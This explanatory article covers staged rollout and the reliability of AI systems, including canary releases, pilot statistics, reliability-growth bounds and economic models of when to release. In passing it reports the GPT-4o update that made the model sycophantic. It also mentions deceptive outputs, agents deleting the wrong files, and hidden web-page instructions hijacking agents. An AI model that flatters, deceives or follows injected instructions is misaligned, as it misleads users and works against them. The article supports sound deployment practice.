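# Deployment timing, staged rollout and the reliability of AI systems

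## What reliability means and how AI systems are released in stages

Companies often release an AI system when it can do a task but can't yet do it reliably. They usually manage this with a staged rollout, in which the developer gives the system to successively larger groups of users and decides at each step whether to continue the rollout, pause it or withdraw the system. Software companies developed the method for ordinary online services, and AI developers adopted it.

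Suppose two AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) handle refund requests for an airline, and each gets 90 requests in 100 right. The first fails on the ten requests that involve a foreign currency, so the airline can send those to a clerk and leave the rest to the software. The second has a 10% chance of failing on any request, so a clerk would have to check all hundred. If staff put the same hundred requests to each agent five times, the first gets the same 90 right every time, while the second gets only about 59 right on all five tries (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but still be unacceptable as a system that acts alone.

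### Capability, reliability, failure rate and exposure

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Developers usually report it as an average success rate on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Reliability is how dependably the system does what it can do. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries treat reliability, then divided the concept into four parts. A consistent agent gives the same result when someone repeats the request. A robust agent copes with small changes, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". A predictable agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Safety, in their narrow sense, means that failures do limited harm, such as misnaming a folder rather than deleting it. The reliability gap is the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably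 when it is deployed.

Engineers have an older and stricter definition. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a US government framework now under revision, takes it from an international standard, under which a reliable item works "as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Calculating the probability of this requires an agreed meaning of failure, a list of the demands the system will face and how often each comes up, and known operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI agents lack all three. Failure is hard to define because an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. An agent can also meet web pages and tools that nobody listed at design time, and the software around it keeps changing. They offer their four-part measure as a working substitute until researchers settle these questions.

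In *New Paper*, a plain-language summary of the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the distinction between accuracy and reliability would in principle stop mattering once a system was accurate enough, since a system that never fails is trivially consistent. For high-stakes, unsupervised work, they put this threshold somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, a range based on judgement rather than measurement. Below it, they argue, a deployer needs to know both how often a system fails, which accuracy measures, and how it fails, which reliability describes.

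Failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, such as per task, per conversation turn or per mile. The number depends heavily on the unit. A chatbot that fails on 1% of turns will fail at least once in about 18% of twenty-turn conversations, if the failures are independent. Exposure is the amount of use a system has had, and so the number of chances it has had to fail. Zero failures in five million tasks is much stronger evidence of reliability than zero failures in fifty, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing the exposure.

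### The stages of release

A cautious release can pass through seven stages, although companies merge or skip some of them. It starts with offline tests, in which developers run the new version on stored inputs, without involving users. *The road to better completions* describes how GitHub does this for Copilot, its coding assistant. The team inserts the model's suggestions into real code, checks whether the program still builds and passes its tests, and then has a separate language model grade the suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness. GitHub runs more than 4,000 offline tests on Copilot, most of them automatically. At this stage, developers learn whether the new version does known tasks correctly and decide whether it is worth people's time, but they cannot learn how users will respond to it.

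The next stage is use by staff. GitHub has its own developers and outside partners work with models side by side and collects their views on readability, trust and "taste". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar step, informally called "vibe checks", in which experienced model designers spend time talking to a new model. People can notice faults that nobody has written a test for yet, but their impressions are hard to act on because someone has to weigh them against test scores. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers felt that an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, was slightly off. The update had good scores, and OpenAI released it but began withdrawing it within days.

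In shadow running, engineers feed live inputs to the new version alongside the current one, but log its outputs instead of showing them to users. They can compare the two versions on the same requests and see whether the new one is slower, crashes or gives different answers. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that the company used shadow testing in more than 75% of its critical online uses in 2025 and planned to extend it to all of them. The method suits Uber's many prediction models, which give one output for each input. It works less well for conversations, because after the first exchange the user is replying to the current version, and the shadow version has to continue from answers it didn't give. A version that passes then starts serving real users.

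A canary release sends a small share of live traffic to the new version first, to catch faults before everyone has it. Engineers compare the group on the new version (the canary) with the group on the old one (the control). In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, the error rate across the whole service is 1%, instead of the 20% that an immediate release to everyone would have caused. Such a small increase is hard to see in the total, so engineers have to break the errors down by version. The canary must also run long enough to receive a representative mix of requests. One that runs only at a quiet hour will probably miss faults that appear under heavy load. If the canary does clearly worse than the control, the team pauses the release or rolls it back, which returns users to the earlier version. Uber's platform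 does this automatically when errors, delays or processor use pass a set threshold.

An A/B test splits users in the same way but measures whether they do better with the new version. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. GitHub ships a Copilot model only when statistically significant improvements hold up in developers' real work. The results depend heavily on the choice of measure. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for how often developers accepted its suggestions, then realised that this could favour a large number of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

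A limited preview gives a chosen group longer access, often with restrictions on what the system may do. Releasing a system with limits on users, tasks, places, permissions or autonomy is called constrained deployment. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases, for users who wanted to give direct feedback. A preview can reveal problems that take weeks of use to appear, and the developer can then widen access, tighten the limits or stop. Volunteers are seldom typical users, though, so good results from them are weaker evidence than the length of the preview suggests.

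General release opens the system to everyone. Developers see the full range of users and requests only at this stage, when responding to failures is also harder. They can roll back the system, restrict it or issue a patch, which is a change that removes an observed failure through retraining, filtering, new instructions or new code. Some governments now include gradual release in their rules. In July 2025, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) published a technical standard for government AI that covers systems from design to monitoring (DTA, 2025). DTA's *Statement 35* requires agencies to phase in new systems, for example by splitting traffic between versions or starting with a subset of users. DTA's *Statement 36* recommends, but does not require, automatic rollback for critical failures that the agency has defined in advance. A person decides how to handle any other failure.

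### Canary release in cloud software

These methods are older than today's AI products. *Canary Release*, an article on software developer Martin Fowler's website, credits the online company IMVU with pioneering a system that automatically rolled back a release when business measures fell by a statistically significant amount. Davidovich and Chamley write in *Canary analysis* that Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users.

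*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a service of the same name that monitors software updates across Azure, Microsoft's cloud. More than 300 updates went out every day, and testing could not catch every fault because the test machines differed from the real ones in hardware, software versions, workload and the other components they had to work with. Azure therefore released each update in a fixed order: a staging environment, canary, pilot, a lightly used region, a busier region, and then the remaining regions in two halves. Each phase included a wait, which Azure calls "bake time", long enough for most of the faults that testing missed to appear on a small scale.

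Gandalf's analysis has three steps. It first forecasts the normal number of each kind of fault from the previous 30 days and flags any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. It then looks for the update responsible by counting each fault as a vote for the updates that reached the machine before it and a veto against those that arrived afterwards, with more weight on recent updates. Finally, a classifier trained on past cases gives a "go" or "no-go" decision based on how many machines and customers the fault affects. A fast analysis covers the hour on either side of an update and takes about five minutes. A slower one covers 30 days, because some faults appear only when a particular use triggers them. One fault appeared more than 32 hours after the update that caused it.

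Over eight months of use in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines. No bad update to that software caused a high-impact outage, and 99.2% of suspicious updates were stopped before reaching what Azure calls production. Customers also use the pilot regions, which come before production, so some of these updates may still have affected them. The figures come from the team that built Gandalf, and they don't show how many outages would have happened without it. Li and colleagues also describe a case in which staff overruled a correct warning. Gandalf gave a no-go in the canary regions, but the team responsible for the update said it hadn't caused the failures, and the release manager let it through. A second no-go in the pilot regions prompted a closer look, which found a regression, meaning that the update had broken something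 that previously worked.

### Why AI releases are harder to judge

Gandalf can count crashes, reboots and error codes, but an AI system usually produces none of these when it gives a customer the wrong refund policy. The reply still arrives on time and in good English. Burns (2025) points out in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk on Microsoft's Azure Copilot assistant, that an AI release rarely gives a clear signal that it is working or broken. Engineers have to estimate quality across many different user inputs, and any change to the model or its instructions may improve some answers and worsen others.

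Suppose an old version answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and a new one answers 920. The new version may have fixed 20 answers and broken none, or it may have fixed 60 and broken 40, and the score would be the same. In the second case, people can no longer rely on the system for 40 questions it used to answer correctly. An automatic rollback rule based on the average score would still let the update through, because the canary's average is higher than the control's.

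Combining changes can cause further problems. The GPT-4o update included several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please the user.

### Why the reliability gap exists

Commercial pressure to release early explains part of the gap. The rest comes from limits in the evidence that developers have when they decide.

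Most benchmark results are averages, often from a single run. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent gets the same average score whether it fails on known tasks or at random, and whether it makes a formatting error or deletes files.

Conditions in real use also differ from those in tests. Users phrase requests in unexpected ways, companies move their databases, and outside services change the format of their replies, while the typical benchmark stays fixed.

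Rare failures usually appear only after a great deal of use. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks will probably not appear in a trial of 1,000 tasks, but it will appear about ten times a day in a system that handles a million tasks daily.

Evidence that one version of an AI system is reliable is weaker evidence about the next version. If an agent completes 50,000 tasks without a serious failure and its developer then retrains it, that record applies to the new version only to the extent that the two behave alike, which someone has to check. Suppliers can update a model automatically, so the deployer may not have chosen the change. The DTA therefore tells Australian agencies to work out how automatic updates would affect a live system, including whether the agency can turn them off.

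### Ordinary failures and attacks

All of this concerns failures in ordinary use, where nobody is trying to make the system fail. Attackers cause other failures, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page so that an AI agent reading the page follows them. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their measurements, and NIST lists security and reliability as separate characteristics.

Developers may also treat the two differently when they decide whether to launch. In the process OpenAI described in May 2025, the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception served more to track progress. After the GPT-4o episode, the company committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch as well.

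Evidence on staged release covers both failures in ordinary use and failures caused by attackers, but the two should not be combined into one failure rate. A fault that affects one request in a million stays rare in ordinary use as long as the mix of requests stays much the same, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it on purpose, as often as the system allows. If a system completes a million tasks for cooperative users without failing, that is therefore good evidence that it will work for the next cooperative user, but very little evidence that it will withstand an attacker.

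## How much use it takes to find and remove rare failures

A pilot without failures puts an upper limit on how often the system is likely to fail, though it doesn't prove that the system never fails. Developers can calculate this limit from the amount of use with a simple formula known as the rule of three.

### The rule of three

If a system fails on each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls as p rises, and it is 5% when (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

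After n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 3,000 tasks, the bound is 1 in 1,000, because if the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the calculation to driverless cars. US traffic in 2013 caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

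That is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. If driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If they were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, though driverless taxis have since covered far more. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish before release that the cars are safe enough.

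### A two-week pilot

The same arithmetic applies to an AI assistant. Suppose 1,000 people each use one for ten tasks a day in a 14-day pilot, for a total of 140,000 tasks. The developer then releases it to the public, who use it for 100 million tasks a day. The table shows three kinds of failure in the pilot and after the full release.

| Failure rate | Expected failures in the pilot | Chance of at least one in the pilot | Failures per day after release |
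|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 140 | Almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 75% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.014 | 1.4% | 10 |

The pilot almost certainly misses the rarest failure, which happens ten times a day after public release. For a 95% chance of seeing it before release, the developer would need 30 million tasks. The pilot group would take more than eight years to complete that many, while the public would take about seven hours.

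If the pilot produced no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 47,000, which still allows for 2,100 failures a day after release. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone who has watched a system run for t₀ hours without a failure, and knows nothing else about it, should put the chance of another t hours without one at t₀/(t₀ + t). Counting in tasks instead of hours, a pilot of 140,000 tasks without a failure gives the developer a 50% chance of getting through the next 140,000 without one. The public will run that many tasks in about two minutes.

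Even these figures are too optimistic if failures come in clusters. Suppose the assistant fails on every task for one user in 5,000 because of an unusual account setting. The average failure rate is 1 in 5,000 tasks, so a developer who treated the tasks as independent would expect 28 failures in the pilot. But there is an 82% chance that the pilot produces no failures, because none of its 1,000 users has that setting. Finding faults like this depends more on the number of users than on the number of tasks.

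Tasks in the same conversation can also affect one another, because a model's early mistakes stay in the text it works from. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of benchmark questions without clearing the conversation. They then fitted a statistical model in which the conversation moves between hidden states, each with its own success rate. Including these states improved predictions for Claude on reasoning questions and for GPT-5.2 on coding questions. They conclude that estimates that treat tasks as independent may be overconfident. But they put the questions in an artificial order, so the effect could be larger or smaller in ordinary use.

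A canary release reduces the harm a fault does while engineers repair it, but revealing the fault still takes just as many tasks. Suppose engineers need a week to repair the failure that happens once in 10 million tasks. After a full release, the failure appears within hours and then happens about 70 more times before the repair is ready. In a canary with 1% of the traffic, it takes ten days to appear on average, but then happens less than once more during the week of repair.

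### What repair adds

Developers usually fix the failures they find in a pilot, so the system should be more reliable by the end. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, worked out how much more reliable it should be in the worst case. They consider a program with N faults, defects that each cause failures at a steady rate, and assume that engineers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure.

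A fault that causes failures at a rate of r per task has a chance of e⁻ʳᵗ of causing no failure in t tasks, and so of still being in the program afterwards. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after t tasks is therefore r × e⁻ʳᵗ. This contribution is small when r is large, because engineers have almost certainly found the fault, and also when r is tiny, because the fault rarely causes a failure even if it survives.

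The worst fault is between the two. The derivative of r × e⁻ʳᵗ with respect to r is e⁻ʳᵗ(1 − rt), which is zero when r = 1/t. At that rate, the fault would cause one failure on average during the pilot, and its expected contribution afterwards is 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more, so the expected failure rate from all N faults is at most N/(e·t).

With 100 faults and 140,000 tasks, the bound is about 1 in 3,800. A system would reach it if each fault caused an average of one failure per 140,000 tasks, for a starting failure rate of 1 in 1,400. The pilot would expose about 63 of the faults, and the other 37 would cause about 26,000 failures a day after release. The bound is an average over possible pilots, so an unlucky developer could end up with a higher rate.

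The bound is inversely proportional to the number of tasks run. If engineers could repair every fault instantly, lowering the bound to one in a million would take 37 million tasks, which is ten years of use by the pilot group or about nine hours by the public. The bound is also proportional to the number of faults at the start, so halving that number before release lowers it as much as doubling the length of the pilot.

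Most systems should do better than the bound, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the faults' failure rates are spread evenly across five powers of ten, the system's real failure rate is about a quarter of the bound. In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they derive a less pessimistic bound from research suggesting that the faults' rates follow a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

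Bishop and Bloomfield also compared the original bound with records from real software, including a telephone switching system. The switches sometimes ran more than ten times longer between failures than the bound required. Reliability then dropped after a long period of use, apparently because operators were installing switches at new sites, where different settings and calling patterns exposed new faults. The comparison supports the general trend, but it is weaker evidence that engineers could have predicted the actual level of reliability. Bishop and Bloomfield didn't know the true number of faults and assumed it was 50% more than engineers had already found.

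### How AI systems break the assumptions

The bound assumes that engineers repair each fault the first time it causes a failure. With an AI system, they may never hear about the failure, because a wrong answer about a refund looks much like a right one. If users report one failure in ten and half of the patches work, only one failure in twenty leads to a repair, and the bound rises twentyfold, to about 1 in 190 for the pilot. Bishop and Bloomfield derive the same kind of increase for systems in which engineers need to see several failures before they can diagnose a fault.

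Repairs can also add new faults. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that this matters little in the long run, because further use will expose the new fault just as it exposed the old one. Their argument is reasonable when a repair changes a few lines of code, but retraining can change a model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to the original failure. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) cites research in which changes to a model's version or settings damaged previously stable behaviour. If a developer retrains every two weeks and can't show that the new version behaves like the old one, the exposure count goes back to zero each time, and the pilot could run for years without its bound improving.

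Littlewood and Strigini describe evidence that, even in conventional software, the reliability of some large systems levels off after many fixes, because the next fix is as likely to make the system worse as better.

A third assumption is that people keep using the system in the same way, but a staged rollout deliberately brings in new users, who may use it differently. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o correctly answered 91% of questions on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, but only 55% on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. If RACE-H questions rise from 10% to 90% of a mix of the two, the success rate falls from about 87% to 59%, although the model hasn't changed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84% on the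 two sets, the same shift lowers the rate only from 89% to 85%. Their method assesses a fixed model and doesn't estimate how much repair would improve it.

The hardest assumption to justify is that a system contains a definite number of separate faults, N. Engineers can estimate N for ordinary software from the number of lines of code, but a language model has no obvious equivalent. A developer could group failures by type, but the count would depend on how narrow the types were. "Gets foreign currencies wrong" could be one fault, or fifty if the developer counted each currency separately, which would make the bound fifty times higher.

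Some failures may not come from a fault that can be removed. One of the two airline refund agents always fails on foreign currencies, and engineers can find and repair that fault. The other fails at random, so a patch for one failed request may not prevent the next failure. Bishop and Bloomfield describe an extreme case in which a program has infinitely many, infinitely small faults, and testing and correction leave its failure rate unchanged. A longer pilot would measure the second agent's failure rate more precisely, but the developer would have to improve the model as a whole to reduce that rate.

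### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Some systems need failure rates far below those in these examples. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft is likely to have many critical systems.

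Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait, on average, more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then asked whether testers could save time by repairing faults and extrapolating from the improvement. They used data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. This calculation favors the method, because it assumes that a trend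 from six repairs would hold for all 23.

The returns from testing also shrink at ordinary levels of reliability. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Engineers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to appear and contributes less to the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini also cite 1984 data from E. N. Adams of IBM, in which about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. One customer would probably never see such a fault, but a company running 10,000 copies would accumulate 5,000 years of use in six months.

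Computers are now much faster, so developers can simulate far more use. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this relaxes the limits on testing, but point out that it makes other doubts more important, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that judges the results is right. Suppose an AI system fails once in 100,000 tasks, and an automatic grader wrongly flags one correct answer in 1,000. A million simulated tasks would produce about ten real failures and about 1,000 false alarms, which someone would have to sort through. Missed failures would be worse, because the developer might never find out about them.

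Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea that their work set a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The reliability a developer can show depends on the system, the evidence available and what engineers already know about similar systems.

### Getting more from limited use

The developer can do better by using evidence from before the pilot. In the forecast that gave a 50% chance of another 140,000 clean tasks, the developer started with no knowledge of the system. If an earlier version had completed a million tasks without a failure and the new version behaved identically, the developer could count all of them, and the chance would rise to 89%. If the versions differed enough that the old record counted as only 100,000 tasks, the chance would be 63%. The developer therefore has a good reason to change as little as possible between versions, for example by keeping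 the same model and repairing the code around it.

Assessors must judge how much weight to give earlier evidence, and that judgement can easily decide the result. Littlewood and Strigini show that if someone tests a system for 1,000 hours and concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million more, they must essentially have believed this before the test. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore use a range of starting beliefs. For example, an assessor might expect a model to succeed on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks and give that belief the weight of 30 to 100 observations. The resulting range of reliability estimates shows how much the answer depends on the assessor's opinion.

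Developers can also test difficult cases more often than they occur in real use. Suppose one refund request in 1,000 involves a foreign currency. A developer sampling requests at random would need about three million to get 3,000 foreign-currency cases, but could instead write 3,000 test cases. If the agent handles them all correctly, the rule of three puts its failure rate on these cases below 1 in 1,000, so they would cause at most one failure per million requests. This works only if the developer knows how common the cases are and the test cases resemble real ones. The developer also needs evidence about the other 999 requests in every 1,000, since the agent may fail in ways nobody thought to test. Kalra and Paddock recommend scenario tests and simulation for similar reasons, but they expect uncertainty to remain and suggest that pilots may be an essential step before widespread use.

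Less serious failures can provide evidence about rare, serious ones. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a mailing-list reply to the RAND report, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, so crash data accumulate much faster. By Bishop's reading of the RAND figures, 100 cars each driving 10,000 miles in a year would be enough to show that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers. Seat belts and air bags would still prevent most crashes from becoming fatal.

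The suggestion makes the problem much smaller, but Bishop's figure of a million miles assumes that the cars have no crashes. Google's cars had already been in 11 crashes over 1.3 million miles, although most were too minor to require an official report. Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would take 65 million miles to show a 20% improvement in the crash rate. Crash counts are also a poor guide to deaths if driverless cars have different kinds of crashes from human drivers.

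An AI developer can use the same approach when a person must approve risky actions. Suppose an agent tries to delete the wrong file once in 10,000 tasks, and the reviewer misses one such attempt in 100. Only one task in a million would end with a lost file, so the pilot would probably lose no files. But it would produce about 14 attempts, enough for a rough estimate of how often the agent makes the mistake. The developer could measure the reviewer's miss rate separately by planting bad requests.

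Finally, a deployer can limit the harm from each failure, so the system doesn't need to be as reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidance for British nuclear regulators that didn't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower risk had to use separate safety mechanisms. These work best when they fail for different reasons. In experiments where different teams wrote separate versions of the same program, the versions failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs were difficult for all of them. A second language model that checks the first may also fail on the same inputs, whereas a spending limit in the payment software works even if both models misinterpret the request.

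With a limit of $50 per refund, an agent that wrongly pays out once in 3,800 tasks loses at most 1.3 cents per task on average. An airline might accept that in a two-week pilot, where the expected loss would be under $2,000. At 100 million tasks a day, the same failure rate could cost $1.3 million a day.

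## Arguments and models on when to release an imperfect system

Releasing an imperfect system exposes people to its failures, but they get its benefits sooner, and the failures show what needs repair. Economists who have modelled this choice disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to release AI systems faster or more slowly, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people discover that a system is harmful and whether people can still withdraw it by then.

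### A worked example

Suppose an airline plans to use a refund assistant for a year. The assistant brings benefits of b per month to the airline and its customers. There is a probability p that it has a serious fault, which would also do h of harm per month. Assume that a month of full use always reveals the fault, and that the airline then withdraws the assistant. Releasing it is better than never releasing it if

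(b − p × h) + 11 × (1 − p) × b > 0

The first bracket is the expected value of the first month. The rest is the benefit over the other 11 months, which the airline gets only if there is no fault. If b is $1 million, h is $5 million and p is 30%, the airline should expect to lose $0.5 million in the first month and gain $7.7 million afterwards, for a total of $7.2 million. With the same b and h, release is worthwhile unless the chance of a fault is above 75%.

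The airline could instead give the assistant to 5% of customers for a month, then release it to everyone if no fault appears. This cuts the expected loss in that month from $500,000 to $25,000, but the other 95% of customers have to wait. The table shows the expected value over the year. In the last column, customers who start using the assistant cannot stop, so any harm continues until the end of the year.

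| Choice | Airline can withdraw it | Airline can't withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | $7.2 million | −$6.0 million |
| Pilot certain to reveal a fault | $7.7 million | $7.0 million |
| Pilot with a 50% chance of revealing it | $7.1 million | $0.7 million |
| Pilot with a 5% chance of revealing it | $6.5 million | −$4.9 million |

If the airline can withdraw the assistant, a pilot release is better than immediate full release only when it has at least a 60% chance of revealing the fault. If the airline can't withdraw it, a pilot release that is likely to reveal the fault turns a large expected loss into a gain, but if the pilot release would reveal almost nothing, the airline is better off not releasing the assistant at all. Small pilot releases tend to miss rare failures, so their value depends on which failures the developer is worried about.

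### Cars that are slightly safer than people

The best-known argument for early release concerns driverless cars. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compares allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. It uses a model of US road deaths with different assumptions about how quickly people switch to the cars, how quickly the cars improve and how much more people drive as a result. Waiting didn't reduce deaths in the long run under any of the conditions tested, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

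RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two hypothetical release dates for self-driving cars. If the cars went on sale in 2020, when they were 10% safer than human drivers, and improved to about 90% safer by 2035, they would save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators held them back until 2040, when they were nearly perfect, buyers would adopt them faster, but the cars would save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

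This result arises because even a small safety advantage saves many lives over several decades, and because the cars improve faster when they drive more miles. Waiting would lead to few additional deaths if developers could make the cars much safer without putting many of them on the road, but Kalra and Groves thought this was implausible.

The cars in this argument are already safer than the drivers they replace, so it doesn't support releasing a system that is worse than what it replaces. The 10% rule would also be hard to apply, because Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing so small an improvement would take more than 11 billion miles of driving. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, and said the right time for release was probably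 between "better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a driverless vehicle company, and states that this did not influence the research.

Families for Safe Streets, a road-safety group, wants regulators to put the burden of proof on the companies. Under its proposal, described by Streetsblog NYC (2026), companies would start with simulation, move to controlled use on real roads, and demonstrate safety at every stage before full deployment. The group credits this kind of supervision for the very low number of passenger deaths in US commercial aviation. Its plan could still allow cars on the road early, but in small numbers, which would slow the learning that Kalra and Groves rely on.

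### Slow adoption when harm is irreversible

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some sectors that adopted it will then be unable to switch back. They give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to remove language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

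In the model, a sector should adopt the new technology when

gain this year > μ × λ × η × (future loss if the sector is stuck with it)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which the harm would appear if the technology is harmful, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, these are 20%, 5% and 50%, so their product starts at 0.5% a year. But the future loss is very large, because the damage is one to five times the sector's output and continues indefinitely.

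As years pass without a disaster, people slowly become more confident that the technology is safe. With these numbers, 20 years without a disaster lower the probability of harm from 20% to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth leads to slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. The effect reverses if the damage is smaller than the technology's output.

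These dates depend heavily on the starting point. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the two technologies are equally good in the first year, so early adopters gain nothing at first and little is lost by waiting. In the 2.6% case, their formula has no sector adopting for about the first 18 years. They describe the paper as a first attempt and advise caution about its conclusions.

Their most important assumption is that people learn about the harm at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by use. If 5% of the economy adopts a harmful technology in Gans's model, there is a 5% chance that regulators discover the harm. When regulators can reverse adoption, learning becomes a reason to adopt faster, even if the first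 period has an expected loss, as in the airline example. When they can't reverse it, optimistic regulators should slow down, while pessimistic ones may allow a little use to learn about the harm.

Both kinds of learning occur with real AI systems. Gans notes that testing before release works well for products such as drugs, where laboratory conditions resemble those in use, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Learning by use is the more realistic assumption for an airline's refund assistant, because its rare failures appear only after a lot of use. The airline can also usually switch the assistant off.

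Switching off an AI agent prevents further failures but doesn't undo past ones, such as sending a payment to a criminal or deleting the only copy of a file. A developer can make learning by use safer by withholding permission for actions like these until the agent has a track record on easier ones.

### Mandatory pilots and liability

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, add a limited pilot and ask who should decide on it. In their model, a developer can sell an AI system to a few users, learn something about its harms, and then release it to everyone or withdraw it. The chance of learning something useful rises quickly with the first users and more slowly after that. If it equals the share of users raised to the power of 0.1, a pilot with 5% of users has a 74% chance of producing useful information. The chance falls to 22% with a power of 0.5 and to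 5% with a power of 1, as Gans assumes. If those were the odds of revealing a fault in the airline's assistant, only the 74% pilot would be better than immediate release.

When uncertainty about the harm is low, both the developer and the regulator would skip the pilot and release the system to everyone. When uncertainty is higher, the developer releases the system to more users than the regulator would, because the developer bears only part of the harm.

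Making the developer pay for all the harm would solve this if everyone agreed about the risks, but it doesn't work when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose a release would earn $5 million, the regulator expects it to do $10 million of harm to other people, and the developer expects only $2 million. Even if the law makes the developer pay for all the harm, it will release the system because it expects to earn more than it pays. Limited liability weakens the incentive further, since a company can't pay more than it has.

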